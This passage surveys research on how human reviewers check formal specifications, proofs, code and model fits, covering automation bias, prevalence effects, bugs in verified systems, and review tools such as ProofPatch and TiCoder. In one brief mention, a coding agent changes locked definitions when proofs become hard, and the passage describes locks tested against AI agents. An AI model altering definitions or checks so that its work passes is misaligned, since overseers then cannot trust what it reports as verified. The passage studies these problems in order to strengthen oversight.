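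These rates describe groups, and one reviewer may do much worse. A group rejects the model if more of its members pick the real plot than chance would explain. In a lineup about the 2012 American presidential election, 12 of 72 people picked the real plot. Chance alone would produce about four, so this is strong evidence of a difference, but each of the other 60 people would have missed it as the only reviewer.

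Li and colleagues argue that the lower rates are not a weakness, because the tests reject models over departures too small to affect any later conclusion. On their logarithmic scale of departure, the test for curves typically rejected a model at about 2 and people did so at about 3.25. Li and colleagues judged from example plots that a curve becomes a real problem at about 3 to 3.5.

That argument is partly circular, because Li and colleagues chose the threshold by eye and then found that human judgments came closest to it. The experiment didn't measure whether the smaller departures would have changed any later result, and they acknowledge that further work must establish how much departure is too much.

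The answer also depends on what the model is for. Suppose an engineer has metered the inflow of a tank at 2 m³/min but has to fit k and A. The model makes outflow proportional to the level, but the real outflow is proportional to the square root of the level. If the recorded levels stay between 1.8 and 2 metres, the best fit is off by about a millimetre at most, which no one would see in a plot. But if the inflow rises by 1.5 m³/min, the model settles at 3.5 metres and the real tank at 6.1. A test sensitive enough to detect the millimetre error would therefore help an operator who needs to predict the level at the higher inflow.

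People also missed some large departures. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues trained a computer-vision model to judge residual plots and tried it on the same lineups. On nearly the same scale as before, the conventional tests and the computer-vision model rejected almost every plot with a departure above 4. People did so only when the departure was above 5, well past the level that Li and colleagues had called a problem. The computer-vision model's overall sensitivity fell between that of people and that of the tests, and all three agreed in only about half of the cases.

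People do better when the data break a test's assumptions. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook compared lineups with conventional tests in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*. According to Li and colleagues, people beat the test by a large margin in an experiment with contaminated data. A reviewer therefore has good reason to use both lineups and conventional tests.

*Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-vision tool for reading residual plots, because reading them by hand is slow and different analysts can reach different decisions. The tool may be useful for screening large numbers of fits. But if an AI system tries hundreds of equations and keeps the one with the cleanest residuals, a clean plot is weak evidence, whether a person or software reads it, because the system selected for it.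 Measurements that the system had no access to would be a better test.

### What expertise can add

The people in these experiments were not experts, and education made little difference to how well they read plots. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) combines results from ten lineup experiments, with 2,321 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks. For a lineup of average difficulty, the researchers estimated that a person with a graduate degree had a 38% chance of picking the real plot, compared with 34% for an otherwise similar person with a high-school education. Practice made people faster but generally not more accurate.

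The lineup's difficulty mattered far more. By the same estimates, the person with a high-school education would succeed 83% of the time on a lineup one standard deviation easier than average, but only 5% of the time, the same as guessing, on one that was one standard deviation harder. Individuals also differed substantially in skill, so a reviewer's record on cases with known answers is probably a better guide than a degree.

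These results don't measure how much subject knowledge helps, because lineups deliberately remove axis labels and other context that could bias the viewer. A hydraulic engineer who saw the labels might remember that water usually drains through a hole in a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, and question the model regardless of how its residuals looked.

Experts can also say which values are plausible. This catches gross errors, such as a negative drain coefficient or a thousandfold mistake in units. It can also make up for missing data, but then the conclusion depends on the expert's judgement. Suppose an engineer says the buried tank's k must lie between 0.6 and 1.4. Among the parameter sets that fit, the level after the second inflow would then settle between 4.1 and 7 metres, so the tank is unsafe. If the engineer instead gives a range of 0.6 to 2.5, the lower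 end drops to 3.2 metres, and the tank could be safe or unsafe. The engineer cannot use the measurements to choose between the two ranges.

The source of such a range therefore matters. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that values measured in a test tube can be substantially wrong for a living cell. Similarly, an engineer's sense of a normal drain coefficient comes from other tanks and may be wrong for the one being modelled.

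Research on judgement has often found that people, including experts, give ranges that are too narrow. If an expert is well calibrated, his or her 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. An organisation can test a reviewer by asking for 90% ranges on, say, 20 parameters that it is about to measure. About 18 of the measured values should fall inside the ranges. If only 12 do, the organisation should widen that reviewer's ranges before using them to rule out a parameter set.

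## Does a checker's report of success make reviewers miss more?

People often review a formal statement, a program or a set of fitted values after software has reported that the proof checks, the tests pass or the fit converges. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how such reports affect people, mostly in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two mistakes that this bias can cause. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, and commission errors when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

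A related term, complacency, means that people monitor a system less well once automation does part of the work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with a lack of advice, while Skitka counts errors from either as automation bias.

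### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Skitka's report describes an experiment that she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions about another 6. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right.

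Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that it failed to announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. But they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.7 compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. The aid therefore improved average performance but made students much worse at handling the events where it failed, which may matter more in a safety review.

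On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types.

In a follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared students working alone with students in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss unannounced events. It may be easier to remember to check an instruction that has just appeared than to look for a problem without a prompt.

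Experienced people make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

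### A correct answer to a different question

In the flight simulator, the aid and the gauges reported on the same conditions, so a student who doubted an announcement could look at the gauge and see that the aid was wrong. A proof checker is almost always right about whether the proof is valid, but the reviewer has to decide whether the statement is faithful. The reviewer may wrongly treat the checker's report of success as settling both questions. For example, someone who sees "verified" next to the tank's theorem may conclude that the water always stays below 4 metres, when the theorem covers only the times when the alarm is on.

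That mistake is closest to an omission error. The checker reports no problem with the alarm clause, so the reviewer doesn't look for one. A reviewer could also make a commission error, for example by doubting the clause but dropping the doubt because the proof succeeded.

It would be reasonable for reviewers to be somewhat less suspicious of a statement that has been proved, because the proof is evidence that the statement is correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 machine-written statements are wrong, 10 because they are too strong to be true and 10 because they are too weak. If a prover succeeds on every true statement, 90 statements remain and 10 of them are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. But all the remaining errors are statements that are too weak, and their share has risen from 10% to 11%. A careful reviewer would therefore spend less time looking for requirements that are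 too strong and at least as much time looking for missing ones, while a biased reviewer would look less carefully for both.

An experiment could test this directly by having reviewers judge statements, some with a seeded weakness, after a random half had been labelled "proof checked". The experimenters would compare detection rates, false alarms, time and confidence with and without the label. They would have to keep the share of faulty statements the same in both halves and tell the reviewers so, because otherwise reviewers could reasonably treat the label as evidence that a statement is correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, they would need roughly 390 judgements of faulty statements per condition, or about 80 people each judging five faulty statements per condition. Kaufman and Murali recruited 86 programmers for their study of postconditions,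 so a study of this size is feasible.

No one appears to have run an experiment on whether a checker's report of success makes reviewers miss more errors. The claim that it does is therefore an extrapolation from studies of other aids.

### Code reviewers who start from an automated review

The closest of those studies, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), collected 72 code reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The programs were 75 to 528 lines long and contained 48 planted issues in total, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. About 70% of the issues affected how easy the code was to maintain, and the rest affected what it did.

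Developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, the researchers wrote the starting review. It named every planted issue, and the researchers told the developers it was automated.

| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Issues of all kinds reported (mean) | Time (mean) | Confidence, 1 to 5 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 42 min | 3.5 |
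| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 min | 3.7 |
| Review naming every planted issue | 100% | 9.6 | 57 min | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not significant. ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The developers found no more of the planted issues than when they reviewed from scratch, even though ChatGPT's reviews included 42% of them on average. If the developers had kept those and found half of the rest, they would have found 71%.

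Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated reviews biased the developers, who concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned and found hardly any other planted issues. That is plausible, but ChatGPT may have named the issues that were easiest to find. If people would have noticed all of those anyway, a developer who searched the rest of the code carefully would still have found about 50% of the planted issues. Comparing the groups on only the issues ChatGPT missed would help separate the two explanations.

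The experiment was also small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that ChatGPT's reviews have almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue. But given the margin of error, developers who find 50% of the issues from scratch could find anywhere from about 33% to 66% when they start from such a review, so a serious harm or a substantial benefit is still possible.

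Automated reviews may also reduce the value of a second reviewer, because two people who start from the same list of comments are more likely to miss the same defects. Developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371. Some of this difference was inevitable, because everyone who received ChatGPT's review of a program began with the same comments and kept most of them. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the automated review only after they have finished their own.

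A list of criticisms shows people where to look for problems, so it is not much like a proof checker's report. But one of ChatGPT's reviews came close to a false report of success, because it listed no issues in a Python stopwatch program that contained four planted ones. The paper doesn't report how well the developers who received that review did.

A clean automated review would have been weak evidence anyway. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT, again running GPT-4, with the human reviewers of 240 real pull requests. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but identified only 10% of the quality issues they had raised. Newer models may well find more, which would leave fewer defects for people to miss but also give them more reason to trust a clean result.

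Comments from other people can help reviewers. In *Primers or reminders the effects of existing review comments on code review*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether showing 85 developers an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug would distract them from others. On a separate psychological test, 70% of the developers were prone to availability bias, the tendency to overweight whatever comes easily to mind. In the code review, however, the comment affected them only when it concerned certain types of bug. It then helped them find bugs of that type that they might otherwise have overlooked, without making them less likely to find other types. Spadini and colleagues therefore describe such comments as reminders.

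This result is compatible with the one from Tufano's team. A single comment about a bug gives reviewers something to look for, whereas a full review may make them think someone has already looked everywhere. A checker's report of success can give them the same impression without giving them anything to look for.

### Doctors with flawed advice

Wrong advice from a language model has a clearer effect than incomplete advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three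 of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

Blinded assessors scored each physician's reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

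The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse flawed advice is than none. Part of the gap may come from error-free advice improving physicians' performance rather than flawed advice worsening it. The trial does show that plausible errors can still mislead people after a 20-hour course.

The physicians' situation also differed from a proof reviewer's, because the advice they received was wrong about the diagnosis, which they had to decide. The trial is closer to the case of a reviewer who receives a theorem with an AI system's explanation of its meaning. If the system wrongly explains that the theorem proves the water stays below 4 metres at all times, the error is about the question the reviewer has to answer, and the checker's success may make the explanation more convincing.

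### When errors become rare

A checker could also affect reviewers indirectly, by removing some errors before they start and leaving fewer for them to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Their participants searched pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

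Cox (2026) describes the usual explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. People who rarely see a target want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they don't find one. They also raise fewer false alarms.

If this happens in the review of formal artifacts, better AI systems would make reviewers less effective. Suppose the share of wrong statements falls from 20 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. Missed errors would still drop from 6 to 1.2 per 100 statements. But an organisation still relying on its earlier measurement of 70% would expect 0.6, half the true number.

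Later researchers have disputed how general the effect is. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to find a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Only half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays that contained a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
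|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The prevalence effect appeared much as before without the key, but the differences were no longer significant with it. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the rare tool but pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves. However, the group with the key had only ten members, and each saw just 20 tools in the rarest condition, so a real rise from 4% to 10% could easily fail to reach significance.

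Other evidence is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite an experiment in which Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast. Participants slowed down, but their miss rate stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than 3 seconds per display. However, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

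Reviewing a specification is more like reading an X-ray than playing that game. Reviewers spend minutes or longer on each item and can go back to it, so a slip of the finger will seldom decide the outcome. But they could still give up too soon. A reviewer who has approved 50 good specifications in a row may read the next one only until it seems familiar, and stop before constructing a case that might break it. The experiments on specifications can't show whether this happens, because none compared a batch with many errors to one with few.

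### Where verified systems went wrong

There is good evidence about which errors remain after verification has succeeded. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent when messages go missing or a machine crashes. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

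| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool for IronFleet could report that any program had passed |
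| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | None, although the researchers searched for more than eight months |

Most of these bugs are cases of a correct answer to a different question. Verdi's proof assumed that the connecting code would handle the disk properly, just as a proof about the tank assumes that k is right. One of the 11 bugs was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified function. The function computed the right list, but the verification did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory and crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

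A reviewer who judged IronFleet's specification by the program's behaviour would have missed the gap, because the program contained code to recognise repeated requests and ignore them. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. A user who expected the stronger guarantee could still have taken "verified" to include it.

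The other specification bug was in a Chapar sample program that uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. An assertion should have checked that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo, but it checked for the post again. The program had just established that the post was there, so the assertion could never fail.

The bug in IronFleet's build tool is an exception, because the report of success was false. The tool read the first line of the verifier's output and missed a later message that the prover had crashed, so it reported success even for a program that asserted something false. The fault was in a script around the verifier, not in the part that checks proofs. A reviewer can guard against such failures by submitting an obviously false claim and checking that the tool rejects it.

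The study doesn't show that these bugs arose because the proofs made the developers careless about everything the proofs did not cover. Verification removes bugs from the parts it covers, so the remaining bugs would be concentrated elsewhere even if people had read every line with equal care. The developers were also building prototypes to demonstrate a method of verification, and may have spent little time on the connecting code. The study also has no comparison group. Testing for this bias would require two groups of reviewers to read the same connecting code, with only one group knowing that the rest of the system had a machine-checked proof.

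## Which tools help a reviewer find a wrong formal statement?

Submitting a false claim to a verifier tests the verifier. A reviewer can test a theorem in a similar way, by changing it and seeing whether it still holds. Other aids restate the theorem in a form that is easier to judge. The tank's faulty statement, "for every t, if the alarm is on at t, then h(t) < 4", would get very different results from each:

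| Aid | What it can reveal | Result for the alarm statement |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample | The statement is false | Nothing, because the statement is true |
| Test the hypotheses for contradiction | The statement is vacuous | Nothing, because the alarm does sometimes sound |
| Drop a hypothesis | Whether the conclusion depends on it | The level reaches 4.14 m, so the alarm condition is needed |
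| Translate back into English | Content that the notation obscures | "Whenever the alarm is on, the level is below 4 metres" |
| Prove equivalence with a second version | Differences between the versions | A run at 5 m with the alarm off satisfies only one version |
| Show allowed and forbidden examples | What the statement permits | The level passes 4 m while the alarm is off |

Each of the last four results contains a clue to the error, but reviewers will recognise it only if they remember that the operator's requirement had no alarm condition. A tool's accuracy is therefore not the same measure as the accuracy of a person using it.

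### Changing a statement to test it

ProofPatch, the Lean review tool that Che and colleagues built, automates the first three checks. Its running example is a function that moves a whole number x into the interval from lo to hi:

clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x))

One theorem says that the result never exceeds hi, provided that the interval is not empty:

```
theorem clamp_le_hi (lo hi x : ℤ) (h : lo ≤ hi) : clamp lo hi x ≤ hi
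```

Lean has already accepted the proof, but the reviewer wonders whether the hypothesis h belongs in the theorem and uses ProofPatch to remove it. The tool replays the original proof on the shortened statement and then tries nine automatic provers, but every attempt fails. It also searches for a counterexample and finds lo = 1, hi = 0, x = 1, where the function returns 1, above the upper limit of 0. This shows that the hypothesis is needed. The reviewer accepts the theorem because the hypothesis also matches the informal condition about empty intervals.

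A companion theorem is that the result is never below lo, again assuming h. This time the original proof works without h. The informal version doesn't mention empty intervals here, so the reviewer rejects the theorem because it shouldn't assume h.

A failed replay alone would be weak evidence that a hypothesis matters. In another example, the proof of n ≤ n² for natural numbers fails without the hypothesis 0 ≤ n, but an automatic prover finds another proof that doesn't need it. The hypothesis is redundant because every natural number is at least 0.

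To test for contradictory hypotheses, ProofPatch replaces the conclusion with False. If the new statement can be proved, the hypotheses can never all hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" as the condition that no number below N is a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period of every word. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory, and a prover could derive anything from them. Requiring the smaller number to be positive fixes the statement.

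### Why most wrong statements pass these tests

On the 1,527 labelled statements, ProofPatch's automatic checks were usually right when they flagged something (a precision of 0.88 to 0.96), but they flagged only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. These figures imply that about 920 of the statements, or 60%, were unfaithful. About 59% of the statements without a flag were also unfaithful, so passing the checks is almost no evidence that a statement is faithful. Most unfaithful statements are true and consistent but about the wrong thing, so a reviewer can find the error only by comparing the statement with the informal text.

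Dropping the alarm condition from the tank statement produces a counterexample, as dropping h did for clamp, so a tool would report in both cases that the hypothesis is needed. That result is reassuring for clamp, because the informal statement includes the condition, but it is a serious warning for the tank. The operator asked for no such condition, and the counterexample is a run that violates the real requirement.

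In the trial, a needed hypothesis never counted as a flag because nobody compared it with the informal text. A reviewer using ProofPatch could make that comparison, and so might catch more than 8% of the unfaithful statements. But a reviewer might also be wrongly reassured by seeing "hypothesis needed". Che and colleagues did not test the tool with people, so its benefit to reviewers is unknown.

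### Reopening a review when a definition changes

A correct review can become outdated without anyone editing the theorem. Suppose someone rewrites clamp as min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two versions agree on every nonempty interval, but clamp(5, 0, 7) changes from 5 to 0. Every proof in the example file still compiles, and the text of the theorems stays the same.

ProofPatch stores each decision as a receipt with the reviewer's name, the verdict, and fingerprints of the statement and of the project definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. The fingerprints are hashes, as in Garg's library, but ProofPatch computes them from the fully expanded statement that Lean's kernel checks. A change in notation usually leaves a fingerprint unchanged, but a change to a definition alters the fingerprint of everything that relies on it. In the example, rewriting clamp reopens six of the seven reviews.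 Three of the six are of theorems that don't mention clamp but are about another function that calls it.

Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. No real review records existed, so they gave each of the 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions a synthetic approval. ProofPatch reopened 118 of these approvals, including 78 for theorems whose own text had not changed.

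| Method | Reviews reopened | Reopened needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of the statements | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Compare the text of statements, definitions and surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Reopen everything in a changed file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

ProofPatch got its zeros partly because the researchers used its own notion of change as the standard. At least 26 of the 118 theorems still stated the same facts, since the old and new definitions were provably equal. The comparison does show how much rereading the tool could save, but it doesn't measure whether the original approvals were right, and a receipt preserves mistaken approvals too.

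A reviewer can also lock a statement or definition, so that ProofPatch rejects any edit that changes its meaning. This would stop an agent from changing locked definitions when proofs become hard, as the coding agent that Srinivas described did. To test the locks, Che and colleagues altered theorems, making most of them false, then locked them and asked an AI agent to prove them. In one run the agent restored a hypothesis that the researchers had removed, and the tool rejected the file. The tool let no change to a locked statement through in 344 agent runs, some of which were ordinary repair tasks.

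### Looking for known Lean hazards

A static checker can help reviewers who don't know that Lean sets 3 − 5 to 0 for natural numbers. It is a program that searches a statement for risky patterns without needing the informal version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote 12 of these checkers. The subtraction checker reports any line containing a − b unless it can prove from the other hypotheses that b ≤ a, which makes the subtraction safe. Other checkers do the same for divisors that might be zero and for square roots of numbers that might be negative. Another looks for variables that a theorem introduces but never uses, which can mean that part of the problem is missing.

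A problem from FormalMath, another of the audited sets, shows what the subtraction checker is for. With a and b positive whole numbers, the problem defines

M = {a² + 1} and N = {b² − 4b + 5}

and asks for a proof that M is a proper subset of N. On paper, b = 1 gives 2 and b = 2 gives 1, so N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and M lacks only the 1. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 for every b up to 4. The smallest member of N is then 5, but M still contains 2, so the statement is false.

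The checkers automatically prove about 60% of the conditions that hold, which leaves many false alarms. They often miss a condition guaranteed by a variable's type, for example when the type contains only positive numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to filter out false alarms, which cut the warnings on one benchmark from 427 to 277. They report that the filter kept every known hazard. But in their labelled test of 55 warnings from the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real ones.

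Even a perfect checker of this kind could not determine whether a statement has the right quantifiers, covers the whole problem or uses the intended concept. It would pass the alarm statement because it contains no subtraction, division or square root.

### A translation or a second version

Back-translation, which Garg's dashboard offers, turns a formal statement back into English so that someone who can't read Lean can compare it with its source. The translator should not have seen the source, because it might repeat the intended theorem instead of translating the Lean. Even then, a language model may give the familiar meaning instead of the exact one. It could translate `HasSum b t` as "the series sums to t", which omits the requirement of absolute convergence. A more useful translation would spell out what Mathlib's definitions require, but it would be longer and harder to read.

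No controlled experiment appears to have measured whether back-translation helps people find errors. The closest evidence comes from Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which accurate English comments on postconditions brought no significant improvement and incomplete ones did harm. But the participants were programmers who could read the code themselves. An economist who doesn't know Lean has more to gain from a translation but is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

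A reviewer can also have someone formalize the same requirement again without seeing the first version, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. For a specification, this means proving that they allow exactly the same runs. If one version is strictly weaker, an example that satisfies only that version shows the reviewer where to look. For theorems that are already proved, this check is less useful because any two true statements are logically equivalent. It is informative only if the equivalence proof doesn't simply prove both theorems from scratch.

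Automated scoring of machine translations already uses this idea. Che and colleagues describe BEq+, which tests whether a translation is provably equivalent to a reference version. However, a reviewer of a new specification has no trusted reference, and two formalizations of an ambiguous sentence may share a misreading. A failed attempt to prove equivalence is also inconclusive, because the prover may be too weak to find a proof.

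### Do people judge better with examples?

Examples avoid notation altogether. The difficulty is choosing them, since the runs a specification allows are usually far too many to inspect. TiCoder, a tool for checking AI-written code, asks about cases on which the AI's own attempts disagree. A language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It ranks a test t by

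score(t) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test that all five pass scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test first and says whether it gives the right result, and either answer removes a large share of the candidates.

Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", where a single rejected test shows that the user doesn't want duplicates. Only 10% of Kaufman and Murali's participants noticed the same fault in a postcondition for nearly the same function. Reviewers would probably notice it more easily if they saw the output [1, 1] instead of a line of code.

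Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each completed three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
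| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 s |
| First asks whether two tests should pass or fail | 84% | 284 s |
| First asks the user to supply the output of two tests | 64% | 254 s |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was significant. Few other studies have shown that people judge machine-written code better with an aid than without one. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose between, since correct answers left three or four to inspect. The researchers also chose tests that caught one or two of the wrong programs, and a language model won't always supply tests that useful.

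In one task, the program had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 approved it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Some people might therefore have approved a test with the answer 3 if the assistant had proposed it, and TiCoder would then have discarded every correct program.

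Fakhoury and colleagues also report that TiCoder raised the accuracy of generated code by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions. They took the answers to those questions from reference solutions, which simulates a user who always answers correctly, so the figure is little evidence of how often people would end up with correct code.

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) applies a similar idea to specifications in Alloy, a language for modelling systems. In its example, an automatic tool proposes several repairs to a policy about who may open a secure laboratory. One repair forbids employees to own any key that opens the laboratory. The user classifies small scenarios as valid or invalid instead of comparing formulas, and each answer rules out some repairs.

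All these methods depend on disagreement among the candidates. If every candidate contains the same faulty alarm condition for the tank, no test of that condition will separate them, and TiCoder would give such a test a score of 0. A reviewer can avoid this by writing examples from the requirement before looking at the specification. *Crucible* (Emerson, 2023) presents a tool for drawing scenarios that an Alloy model should allow or prevent and then testing the model on them. For the tank, the model should prevent a run that peaks at 4.5 metres with the alarm off, and the faulty statement would fail that test.

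### Examples that mislead

Alloy's analyzer can also choose the examples. It searches every case up to a size that the user sets and displays those that satisfy the model or break a claimed property. Finding no counterexample does not rule one out in larger cases. Users rely on the expectation that most specification errors show up in small cases, which *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) calls the small scope hypothesis.

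In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested whether university students would find the smallest counterexamples clearest, as researchers expected. The students had modelled a scheme for freeing unused computer memory, which fails when memory cells refer to each other in a loop. After looking at counterexamples, they had to add a rule forbidding loops of any length. Of the 35 students who received the smallest counterexamples, 28 gave up on them and switched back to Alloy's ordinary output. Of the other seven, three found the right rule and three forbade only a cell referring to itself, which was what the smallest examples showed.

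Students did no better with the largest counterexamples. Ten of 25 abandoned them, and two of the other 15 found the right rule. The students who stayed may have differed from those who switched, so these figures don't establish which kind of example is better. Still, a correct counterexample can lead people to a repair that is too narrow. A reviewer who sees the tank fail at one particular inflow might make the same mistake by asking for a limit on that inflow. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* also found that minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others.

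Showing reviewers examples that a statement forbids looks more promising. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, asked people to work out the hidden rules of three small invented worlds from pictures. In one world, exactly two creatures had to be eating at any time. Seeing arrangements that broke the rules helped people in all three worlds, while seeing several permitted arrangements at once had no clear effect. In interviews, participants said they guessed which rule a forbidden arrangement broke and then checked that no permitted arrangement broke it too.

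Dyer and colleagues found that people often didn't know which rule to test when a world had many possible ones. Pairs of permitted and forbidden arrangements that differed in only a few details could help them choose. For the tank, such a pair might show the level at 5 metres with the alarm on, which the faulty statement forbids, and with the alarm off, which it allows. But participants never saw the specification itself, so the result concerns learning rules from examples rather than reviewing a formula.

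Sullivan (2023), in *Live Programming for Finite Model Finders*, suspects that examples help less than expected because people can't see which part of a formula produced them. She cites a study in which both novices and experts struggled to inspect Alloy's examples and use them to correct their models. Her prototype displays examples beside the formula and updates them after every edit, showing which ones the edit newly allows or forbids. She had not yet tested it on users.

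### AI as a second reader

A language model can compare a formal statement with its informal source, which none of the kernel's tests can do. Che and colleagues had one, Qwen3.5-122B, judge the same labelled statements. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful ones, while the kernel's evidence flagged at most 8%. The model's flags were correct for about 90% of the textbook exercises it flagged, but for only 40 of the 78 graduate-level statements. The kernel's evidence flagged only eight graduate-level statements, seven of them correctly. Giving the model that evidence did not make its verdicts more accurate.

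Ammanamanchi and colleagues got many more false alarms. They had models check each of 92 problems for six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of its flags were right. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its flags right. Some of the wrong flags may still have been useful, because a flag counted as wrong if it pointed to a real error but put it in the wrong category. The models were better at finding missing conditions and wrong definitions than at judging whether a translation preserved the meaning. Newer models may well do better.

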